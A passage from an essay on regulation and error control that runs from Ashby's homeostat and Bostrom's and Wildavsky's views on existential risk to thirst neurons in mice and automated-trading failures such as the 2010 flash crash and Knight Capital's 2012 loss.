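Ashby's main safeguard is to make the settings change at states nearer to normal than the extremes the organism can survive, so that it starts looking for a better response while it still has time. He illustrates this with Herbert Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. Jennings released a cloud of carmine grains into the water, which does no harm for a short time. *Stentor* bent aside, then briefly reversed the current that carried the grains to its mouth, then contracted into its tube. When none of these responses worked, it broke loose and swam away. The irritation began long before the danger did, so several responses could fail without killing the animal.

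The time-available formula shows how much the trigger's position matters. Suppose a deviation doubles every minute under any wrong setting, each trial lasts a minute, and one setting in ten is right and stops the growth at once.

| Size of deviation that triggers the search | Trials possible before the fatal size | Chance of finding a right setting in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 of the fatal size | 10 | 65% |
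| 1/10 | 4 | 34% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 10% |

An earlier trigger allows more trials, but if it is too close to normal, ordinary fluctuations will set it off and the system will discard settings that work. The length of each trial requires a similar compromise. Ashby warns that a system that changes too quickly may abandon a good setting before its success can show, and one that waits too long may suffer serious damage from a bad setting.

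An organism is defenceless against a harm that does not trigger its defences. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they will chew and swallow a tasteless poison. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a baby she broke and dislocated an arm without complaint, and her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. She could have pulled away from the stove, but she felt no pain to make her do so.

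Even a well-placed trigger fails when the environment changes suddenly. Ashby imagines a homeostat connected to a relay that does nothing until the machine enters one particular state, and then releases a powerful spring that drags the magnets away from the centre. If the homeostat approached that state, it would take no step to avoid it. Ashby calls the homeostat's method "essentially useless" against such "lethal" discontinuities. Living things have the same weakness, which hunters exploit. A stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful for its prey as long as possible, and people who poison vermin must make sure the first dose kills.

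Ashby counts these failures in his theory's favour because he wanted to model the living brain, including its weaknesses, but they are serious faults for an engineer who wants a safe regulator.

Searching at random also becomes more dangerous as the problem gets harder. In one of Ashby's calculations, a setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and a system takes one second on average to find a setting that suits one. Finding a single setting for three environments takes about a minute and a half, and for twenty it takes 3.2 billion centuries. He was concerned with time, but the same calculation applies to danger. If each trial succeeds with probability *s* and kills with probability *f*, the chance of success before death is

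s ÷ (s + f).

If each trial carries a one in a thousand chance of death, a system looking for a setting that suits one environment succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If the setting must suit three environments, its chance of success is 50 per cent, and with four it is 9 per cent. The homeostat's lack of memory adds to the danger. When it adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first, so if the first returns, it has to search again with the same risks.

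The regulator in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that receives only the signals "good" and "bad" searches in the same way. Ashby says that a designer can make its chance of getting trapped among bad states as small as he likes by giving it enough states and enough ways to move between them. This holds only if some action leads out of every bad state. If the environment can enter a bad state that no action can reverse, for example because the animal has died, a larger regulator will keep changing its settings without effect. A fatal error ends the repeated attempts that Ashby considered the essence of the method. He disliked the name "trial and error" because it did not convey this repetition, and he suggested "hunt and stick" instead.

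In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby credits natural selection with setting the trigger in the right place. A mutation that made an animal change its behaviour before its essential variables reached their limits would improve its chance of survival, and many such mutations could build an ultrastable nervous system. Animals whose triggers came too late died and left fewer descendants. Errors that killed individuals could still correct the species, but only because other individuals survived.

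### Bostrom's case against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers errors that would leave no one to learn from them. He classifies risks by whether they affect a person, a group or all of humanity, and by whether the victims can recover. For one person, a stolen car is an endurable loss and death is a terminal one. An *existential risk* is global and terminal, because it threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to drastically and permanently curtail its potential.

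His argument has three premises:

1. After an existential disaster, nobody is in a position to recover and do better next time.
2. Some risks of this kind are real, and human technology is adding to them.
3. People's attitudes and institutions developed through disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics, world wars and the accident at Chernobyl, so they may not suit risks of this kind.

He concludes that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is "unworkable", and that people must instead foresee such threats, prevent them, and accept the moral and economic costs of prevention.

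The first premise is true by definition. In Ashby's terms, an existential disaster is an absorbing state for the whole species, so no surviving population can learn from it. But people may still learn from smaller errors that resemble the disaster. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who accidentally produced a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, so the accident served as a warning about what similar changes might do to smallpox. Such warnings are useful only if they come before the disaster and resemble it enough for people to recognize them.

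Critics have mainly attacked the second premise. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that people can't make a weapon powerful enough to annihilate humanity, and that they can recover from the errors of normal scientific progress. If that is right, humanity as a whole can survive any error, and trial and error remains possible.

Bostrom sets a lower standard of proof for existential risks. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide using the knowledge they have at the time. He also counts all-out nuclear war, as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would recover.

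Neither position is entirely convincing. Humanity's past recoveries are weak evidence that it can recover from anything, because if it had ever failed to, nobody would be here to discuss it. How much people should give up to prevent a disaster depends on how likely it is, not just on whether it can be ruled out, and Bostrom offers only a rough ranking of the dangers.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

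Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, had already made the case for learning from error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He was writing about hazards such as nuclear power stations, and about the demand that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against harm. He called this policy "trial without error". His case can be set out in four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new technology, and people discover many of them only by using it.
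2. The same technology often brings both harm and protection, so forbidding it gives up both.
3. A rule against trials until somebody has shown them to be safe prevents people from gaining the knowledge that would make them safer.
4. Successful trials build up wealth, knowledge and skills that also protect people against dangers nobody foresaw. Wildavsky called this ability to recover *resilience*.

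He concluded that a society gains more safety from making many small trials and correcting its mistakes than from trying to prevent every mistake in advance. He still thought prevention sensible where people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it.

The first premise is hard to deny. Bostrom's own list of dangers supports it by including a category for "something unforeseen", because it would be foolish to think that anyone had already imagined every way of destroying the world. Foresight cannot prevent a specific danger that nobody has thought of, but general resilience might help people survive it.

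The second premise is also plausible. Withholding a drug keeps it from poisoning patients, but some may die for lack of it, and their deaths are irreversible. Caution can therefore cause irreversible errors too, though they are harder to see.

The third premise is weaker when a trial could end in disaster for everyone, because successful trials then give little evidence of safety. Suppose the disaster would be so bad that people should accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of it per trial. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is that low, they would need about three million trials without a disaster. If the chance were exactly one in a million, running that many trials would have a 95 per cent probability of causing the disaster. Evidence of safety would have to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of how the technology works or trials too small to do lasting damage.

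The conclusion also depends on errors staying local. Suppose a thousand laboratories each run an experiment with one chance in a thousand of going badly wrong. If an accident destroys only the laboratory where it happens, the expected loss is one laboratory, and the others can learn from it. If any accident would destroy all of them, the chance of losing everything is 63 per cent, and each additional experimenter raises it. Spreading trials among many independent experimenters is therefore an excellent way to learn when each can harm only itself, as with animals under natural selection.

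Wildavsky's fourth premise does not solve this problem, because resilience helps only those who can still recover. But resilience can make some otherwise fatal errors survivable. For example, a society with better medicine might survive an epidemic that would have destroyed a poorer society.

### Where the two disagree

Bostrom and Wildavsky agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom includes industrial accidents such as Chernobyl and Bhopal in his list of disasters that shaped people's attitudes by trial and error, and he does not claim that people failed to learn from them. Wildavsky's defence of small trials doesn't require anyone to take a step known to be fatal.

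Bostrom and Wildavsky disagree partly about facts. Bostrom thinks that technology is creating dangers from which humanity could not recover, and that people can foresee enough of them to make prevention worthwhile. Wildavsky had much less confidence in foresight, and thought that attempts to prevent speculative dangers usually made people less safe overall. Evidence could in principle show how often past predictions of harm came true and how many people died because a useful technology came late. Evidence about disasters that have never happened is much harder to get.

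Wildavsky and Bostrom also differ over which errors are survivable, and for whom. A country can survive an accident that kills a hundred of its people and change its rules afterwards. Wildavsky treats society as the learner and accepts that some of the errors it learns from will harm individuals. Bostrom is concerned with cases where society itself is the victim. Someone could consistently accept Wildavsky's view for new drugs and Bostrom's for engineered epidemics, but would still have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone knew which kind of error it might cause.

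Another criticism published by the IEET is that Bostrom concentrates on the worst consequences of risk-taking and neglects the opportunities it opens up. This overlooks that he also counts it as an existential disaster if humanity survives but something permanently stops it from developing its potential. A worldwide ban on new technology might therefore qualify if nobody could ever lift it, but a temporary ban would not, since people could repeal it if it proved mistaken. This gives a limited reason for caution, because a delay is usually easier to reverse than an extinction, although deaths during the delay cannot be undone.

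Some precautions make a trial less dangerous without preventing it. Bostrom discusses microscopic machines that could copy themselves and consume the living world, a runaway process of the kind the time-available formula describes. He suggests that engineers could build machines that do not copy themselves, make them depend on a chemical not found in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. These measures would make a mistake more likely to stay small enough to learn from, but Bostrom doubts that people would always take them. Engineers can use nuclear technology solely for reactors, which could not destroy the planet, but governments have also used it to build weapons.

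## Acting on causes and early warnings

If the first serious error would be fatal, a regulator has to act before that error happens, so it needs information from a source other than the outcome. Ashby's mouse gets this information by smelling the cat. Engineers call such cause-controlled regulation *feedforward*. Conant and Ashby preferred it even where errors are not fatal, and dismissed error control as primitive and inferior.

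They based this verdict on Conant's theorem, which ranks only the best possible regulators of each kind. Real regulators have imperfect sensors and knowledge, as Cziko and Powers's demonstration with the hidden bar showed, so the theorem's ranking does not cover them.

Conant and Ashby give no source or measurements for their example of the cow whose brain warms up when ice-cold air reaches its skin. Even if the account is accurate, it counts partly against them, because the cow avoids a chill by making more heat than it yet needs, and the resulting rise in brain temperature is also an error. They also claim that higher organisms have evolved towards regulation by causes, with error control left only as a reserve. Physiologists can now test that claim by recording from the nerve cells that do the regulating.

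### Thirst in mice

Mammals have to keep the *osmolality* of their blood, its concentration of salt and other dissolved substances, within narrow limits. The water an animal drinks takes tens of minutes to pass fully into the blood, but the animal stops drinking before then, when it has drunk roughly what it needs. If it kept drinking until its blood recovered, it would drink far too much.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from neurons in the subfornical organ of mice, a small brain structure that monitors the blood. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre as the mice moved about. Injections of concentrated salt made the neurons more active, and stronger doses did so more, so the cells do respond to error.

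The researchers then deprived five mice of water for 48 hours before letting them drink. The neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to baseline. Blood samples showed no change in osmolality five minutes after the mice got water. In another experiment, the researchers silenced the neurons with light, and thirsty mice did not drink until the light went off, so the neurons drive drinking.

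The neurons did not quieten at the sight of water or after several hundred licks at an empty bottle. Cold, dry metal in the mouth did quieten them, although it supplied no water. Concentrated salt water at first quietened them as fast as fresh water did, but their activity rose again after about a minute. The early signal therefore only predicts what will happen to the blood, and the prediction can be wrong.

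Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) traced the later correction to the gut in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*. They infused fluids directly into the stomachs of mice. Water reduced the neurons' activity after about 105 seconds on average, while salt solutions raised it in proportion to their concentration, in both cases before the blood changed. If the researchers put salt into the stomach first, the activity rebounded after each bout of drinking, even when the mice drank pure water. So a thirsty mouse responds within seconds to how much fluid passes through its mouth, and a gut signal that depends on how salty the fluid is then confirms or reverses that response.

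These results support Conant and Ashby, though drinking differs a little from the case of the cow, because water is the mouse's own correction rather than an outside disturbance. The signal from the mouth lets the mouse allow for water that hasn't reached its blood yet. Eating is a closer parallel, because food will later make the blood more concentrated. When fasted mice got food but no water, activity in their thirst neurons rose as soon as they began to eat and levelled off within 15 minutes. Blood osmolality had not risen by then, but it had after 45 minutes. When the neurons were silenced, mice ate as usual but drank much less with the meal.

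Another laboratory found anticipation in the neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water (Kim, Madara and colleagues, 2021, *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*). In thirsty mice that knew the routine, these neurons became less active when a water bowl appeared, before the mice had drunk anything. The blood begins to change only 10 to 15 minutes after drinking starts. When the researchers silenced two neighbouring brain regions that also regulate thirst, the response to the bowl disappeared.

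In their commentary *Predicting changes in osmolality*, Yang, Wang and Oka (2021) caution that silencing those regions also alters thirst and drinking, which makes it hard to locate the source of the predictive signal. They also ask how an animal keeps its desire to drink if just seeing water quietens cells that drive thirst. Kim and colleagues accept that nobody has established what this anticipation is for, although preventing overdrinking is a leading proposal.

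The response to the water bowl developed only with training, and the signal from the mouth may be learned as well. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, a recent preprint (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026), describes mice that drank without absorbing the water. Their thirst neurons still became less active, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed so for tens of minutes. But the effect faded with repeated sham drinking. If that result holds up, a mouse relies on the feel of water in its mouth only as long as rehydration follows, so its regulation by causes depends on later information about errors.

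In thirst, error control is more than a backup. Grove and Knight (2024), in *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite*, explain that changes in the blood often start thirst, whereas signals from the mouth and gut usually end it. People become thirsty when their blood osmolality rises by as little as 1 to 3 per cent. The body loses water continually through breath, sweat and urine, with no single event to detect in advance. Because the loss is slow and a small error is harmless, the body can safely wait for the error before acting.

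### Moving the error somewhere harmless

Whether a regulator works from errors or from causes depends on which variable we count as the outcome. When cold air reaches the cow, its skin cools before its body makes more heat. This is error control if the outcome is skin temperature, but cause control if the outcome is brain temperature, because the body responds before the brain cools. A regulator that responds to a *precursor*, a variable that changes before the harm occurs, is error-controlled for the precursor and cause-controlled for the harm.

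The limits on error control still apply, but to the precursor. The skin has to cool before the cow can respond, and different winds will cool it by different amounts. Responding to skin temperature still helps because skin can cool by several degrees without damage and the brain cannot.

A designer can also make a regulator act on an early warning. Suppose a water bath stands inside a larger tank of water, and the thermostat measures and heats the tank. If a draught cools the tank by half a degree, the heater comes on and the bath's temperature hardly changes. But if someone puts a cold flask directly into the bath, the bath cools before the tank does. A drop in the tank's temperature is therefore an early warning of a draught's effect on the bath, but a late and weakened sign that a flask has already cooled it.

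A useful precursor must appear early enough for the regulator to detect it, rule out noise and act. It must also precede the harm in nearly all cases, and should rarely appear when no harm follows.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the harm is rare. Suppose a harm would occur on one day in 1,000. A warning precedes 99 per cent of these harms, but it also sounds on one harmless day in 100. In 1,000 days the regulator gets about 11 warnings, and only one of them is real. Acting on every warning is worthwhile if preventing the harm is worth more than about 11 responses. This is easy to decide for a mouse that only has to run to its hole, but difficult for an official who would have to evacuate a city.

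If a stricter detector gave a false alarm on only one harmless day in 1,000 and still caught as many harms, half its warnings would be real. Usually, though, it would miss more harms or warn later. Even with the original detector, a harm arrives without warning about once in 100,000 days. If the harm is recoverable, the regulator can correct the resulting error afterwards. If it is irreversible, missed warnings limit how long the system is likely to survive.

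Acting successfully on a warning also makes the warning harder to judge. If nothing bad happens, people often can't tell whether they prevented harm or responded to a false alarm. After several such episodes, they may stop responding. A warning doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

### Unknown causes and wrong estimates

A regulator that responds only to causes does nothing about a cause that its designer did not think to measure. It also depends on its estimate of how much each disturbance will affect the outcome.

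Suppose a steady disturbance would move the outcome by 100 units, and the regulator cancels whatever effect it expects. The table compares cause control alone with cause control plus a proportional feedback loop with a gain of 9, ignoring delay.

| What the regulator knows about the cause | Error with cause control alone | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact effect | 0 | 0 |
| An estimate 10 per cent too low | 10 | 1 |
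| An estimate three times too high | −200 | −20 |
| Nothing, because no sensor detects it | 100 | 10 |

The feedback loop alone would leave an error of 10. Correcting for the cause with an estimate that is 10 per cent out would leave the same error, and using both would reduce it to 1. The feedback loop also limits the error when the regulator misses the cause altogether. But if the estimate is three times the true effect, the combination does worse than feedback alone, because the excess correction is larger than the original disturbance. Adding a sensor for the cause therefore helps only if the regulator's estimate is less than twice the true effect. An estimate in the wrong direction always increases the error.

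### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem has a short proof and establishes less than people often cite it for. They cite it to show that a regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates, which the paper's title states outright.

The system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator may choose at random among several responses to the same state. Conant and Ashby call it optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gave one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two led to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by giving the response with the likelier outcome more often, so it would not have been optimal. All its responses to any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The designer can keep one response for each state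 and discard the rest without changing the outcomes. The resulting regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, which gives the mapping from states to responses that Conant and Ashby call a model.

The water bath with six disturbances and three heater settings shows how little the word "model" may mean. If all six disturbances are equally likely, the lowest possible entropy of the final temperature is one bit, with the water ending at 36 °C half the time and at 37 °C the other half. The attendant achieves this by adding nothing when the disturbance would cool the water by zero or one degree, two degrees when it would cool it by two or three, and four degrees when it would cool it by four or five. This rule is the model, and because it groups the six disturbances into three pairs, nobody could reconstruct the six from it.

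The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one correspondence. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, also treat good regulation as a one-to-one mapping. The proof does not require this. If thick insulation makes one heater setting best for every disturbance, the simplest optimal regulator is a heater stuck at that setting. It still maps the system's states to responses, since it assigns the same response to every state, but few people would call it a model.

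Low entropy also does not guarantee a good outcome. If each heater setting added ten degrees more, the attendant's rule would hold the water at 46 or 47 °C. The rule would be just as optimal by the theorem's standard, but it would ruin the contents of the flask.

Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary. They are less careful when they conclude that the brain must model its environment. That would follow only if the brain were both optimal and as simple as possible, and they do not show that it is either. The theorem also doesn't establish how closely a merely adequate regulator must match its system. Most of Powers's subjects did well without noticing that the stick's effect varied.

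Alicea and colleagues argue that disturbances that accumulate and then arrive in bursts of unpredictable size, like avalanches on a pile of sand, challenge the idea of a regulator closely matched to its system. Each burst pushes the regulator away from equilibrium, though it can recover if there is enough time before the next one. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay the same or change slowly. A new kind of disturbance breaks that assumption and is also the kind that a sensor for known causes is most likely to miss.

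### Why bodies and machines keep error control

Many heating systems measure the outdoor temperature and warm the radiators before a frost can chill the rooms. They still need an indoor thermostat, because the outdoor sensor does not detect an open window or a room full of guests. Over the years, the insulation may also deteriorate and the boiler lose power, so a setting that once suited a frosty night becomes too low. Such drift is also why Francis and Wonham's internal model principle requires feedback.

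Thirst works similarly, except that the same neurons respond to both the precursors and the blood. They can respond quickly because of the precursors, and they use the blood to check those signals and detect water losses that have no obvious cause.

This kind of backup works only if the animal or machine can survive the errors that activate it. A cow can recover from slightly cool blood, but a regulator that guards against an explosion cannot use the explosion as feedback. Like the main regulator, the backup must then measure a precursor, such as rising pressure, and preferably a different one, so that either sensor may detect a disturbance the other misses.

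## Automated trading: machines faster than the people who watch them

A person who supervises a machine is also a regulator, usually an error-driven one with a long delay. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters. He compared them to a driver who brakes as soon as he sees danger but whose car may hit a wall before it stops.

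Wiener described human action as "a feedback action". To stop a machine in time, people need the power to stop it and the information that they should. He compared a lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he cannot feel his body's position. The danger depends on how much the machine can do before its owner responds, so even a machine that isn't fast by ordinary standards can be dangerous. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory makes as many bottles as it can, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they want.

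Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He had written a program that learned to beat him at checkers, and Wiener had used such programs as examples of machines escaping their makers' control. Samuel denied that a machine has a will of its own. He argued that its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Applied to delay, his argument implies that people exercise control before the machine starts, so its later speed does not weaken that control. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he later wrote of Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation.

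Samuel's answer works as long as programmers foresee what their instructions will do. But a program can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted. The damage then depends on how quickly the program acts and how slowly people respond. Automated share trading has produced well-documented cases of this.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract, then worth about $50,000, that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash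 Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline at length.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers pause E-mini trading. |
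| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilizes and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 other securities, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop. |

The fund's program also had a fast feedback loop. It was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In the official account, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then sold them on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though buyers were disappearing.

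The pause at 2:45:28 came from Stop Logic, a mechanism designed to prevent cascades of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Many investors leave these orders, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Stop Logic halts trading when such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about half a per cent. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

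As IFM (2011) notes, the pause came exactly when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day. The timing suggests that the pause ended the fall, but the price would have stopped falling eventually, and a single case cannot show what would have happened without the pause. It lasted only five seconds, too short for most people to work out what was happening, so if it helped, it probably did so mainly by giving buyers' orders time to accumulate. The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, an unusual remedy that reversed some of the errors.

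Researchers and traders still dispute the causes. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had before it. The firms that made money by briefly holding contracts between buyers and sellers, including the high-frequency traders, had combined net holdings of no more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The official account drew partly on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent.

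Kirilenko and colleagues also list rival explanations. The market data company Nanex argues that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not push the price down itself. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half the fund's orders were meant to execute immediately, and suggest that the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have stopped moving together as usual. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order patterns hours before the crash. These patterns might have served as an early warning, but a single crash does not show how often they would have given false alarms.

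Euromoney's *Circular trading* reported soon afterwards that the official findings had not convinced everyone in the industry. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with 22 criminal counts in 2015, alleging among other things that just before the crash he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) gave the most cautious summary in *Crash Cart*, saying there was "no one culprit" because the market was already nervous about Europe and short of buyers when the large sale began.

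### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The cause of Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 is much clearer. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's automated order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and, where necessary, split it into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

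In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's software switch to turn on the new code. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

The server was processing 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it sent millions of orders, producing 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. It lost more than $460 million. Less than a year later, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

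Knight's router did only what its programmers had programmed it to do, as Samuel would have predicted. But control in advance failed because the programmers had forgotten what they had put in, and the people watching were too slow to make up for it, as Wiener had feared.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

The delay had three parts, and the SEC's findings show that they were very unequal.

Knight could have noticed the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the open, however, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account, so failure to notice was not the main problem after that.

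Staff took much longer to understand what was happening. The account combined positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool depended on people watching it and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. It also produced late and inaccurate figures when volume was high, which was when staff most needed them quickly.

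Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders reaching those servers activated Power Peg there too. The correction increased the error, as it did in Ashby's wrongly connected automatic pilot.

The technicians needed to understand the fault to repair it, but not to stop the router. Wiener made a similar point with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The boy might drown if he had to search his master's library for the spell to stop it.

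The SEC's totals allow a rough estimate of how much an earlier stop would have helped. The figures below assume that Knight's trades and positions built up at an even pace.

| Time until the router stops | Trades | Unwanted positions, bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion |

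The internal account already had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block orders. At this pace, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. A $200 million limit, if connected, would have been much less likely to be triggered by ordinary business and would still have stopped the router in about 80 seconds, when Knight held 3 per cent of its eventual positions.

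### Checks on orders and checks on prices

When Knight's router failed, the law already required American brokers to guard against this kind of fault. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and its main requirements took effect the following July. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that exceed price or size limits, appear to be duplicates, or would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset financial limit. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

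Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but the SEC found that the firm had never considered in its reviews what would happen if SMARS itself failed. The rule sets out what a firm should check, but Knight's case shows that it does not ensure the checks exist.

Checks made before an order reaches the market act on the causes of disturbances. Trading halts and limits on price movements mostly respond to errors that have already appeared, though much faster than human supervisors do. The two kinds of check miss different problems.

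| Check | What it measures | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order | The order's price and size | That order | Many ordinary orders that add up to a large error |
| Comparison of orders sent with orders received | The router's output | The router | A mistake in the customer's original order |
| Firm-wide financial limit | The firm's positions and outstanding orders | The firm's new orders | Losses below the limit |
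| Price band | The price of a proposed trade | Trades outside the band | Unwanted trades at normal prices |
| Trading halt | Recent changes in price | All trading in a security | Unwanted trades that barely move the price |

Knight required individual orders to be priced within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. This limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have stopped child orders at ordinary prices. The fault was obvious only in the number of orders, and the SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it.

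A firm-wide limit belongs to both categories because it responds to positions the firm has already built up but can act before they bankrupt the firm.

After the flash crash, the SEC approved price limits for individual stocks in June 2010. Trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Moise (2023) writes that these *single-stock circuit breakers* halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade, and that the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly.

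The SEC approved a replacement, called Limit Up–Limit Down, in May 2012. It prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Previously, a mistyped order far from the current price could produce a trade that halted the stock. The band now blocks that trade, and the 15-second wait gives other traders a chance to bring the price back without a halt.

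Neither mechanism can distinguish an error from news. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* examined halts under the 2010 rules and found unusually heavy trading and volatility just before them. When a stock rose sharply on a day with news about the company, the rise tended to last, so a halt may have interrupted a change that reflected real information. Any alarm system can raise false alarms, but in a market people may disagree even afterwards about whether an alarm was false.

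### The halts of 24 August 2015

Worries about the Chinese economy set off heavy selling on 24 August 2015, which severely tested the new bands. Before the market opened at 9:30, the E-mini had fallen to its lower price limit, 5 per cent below the previous close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). A widely traded fund that follows the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5 per cent.

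There were 1,278 trading halts that day. An SEC official said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* that more than 80 per cent involved exchange-traded products. Most of these are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's but whose value depends on the securities the fund holds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* gives a similar estimate of about 85 per cent, or more than 1,000 ETF halts in one morning. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 327 exchange-traded products involved. These figures imply an average of at least three halts per product, so one pause was often not enough.

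The safeguards themselves caused part of the trouble. Nearly half of the securities that ETFs held did not start trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange because of measures meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders normally judge what an ETF is worth from the prices of its holdings. Without those prices, they had less reason to buy an ETF that looked cheap, so its price could fall until trading in the ETF was halted too.

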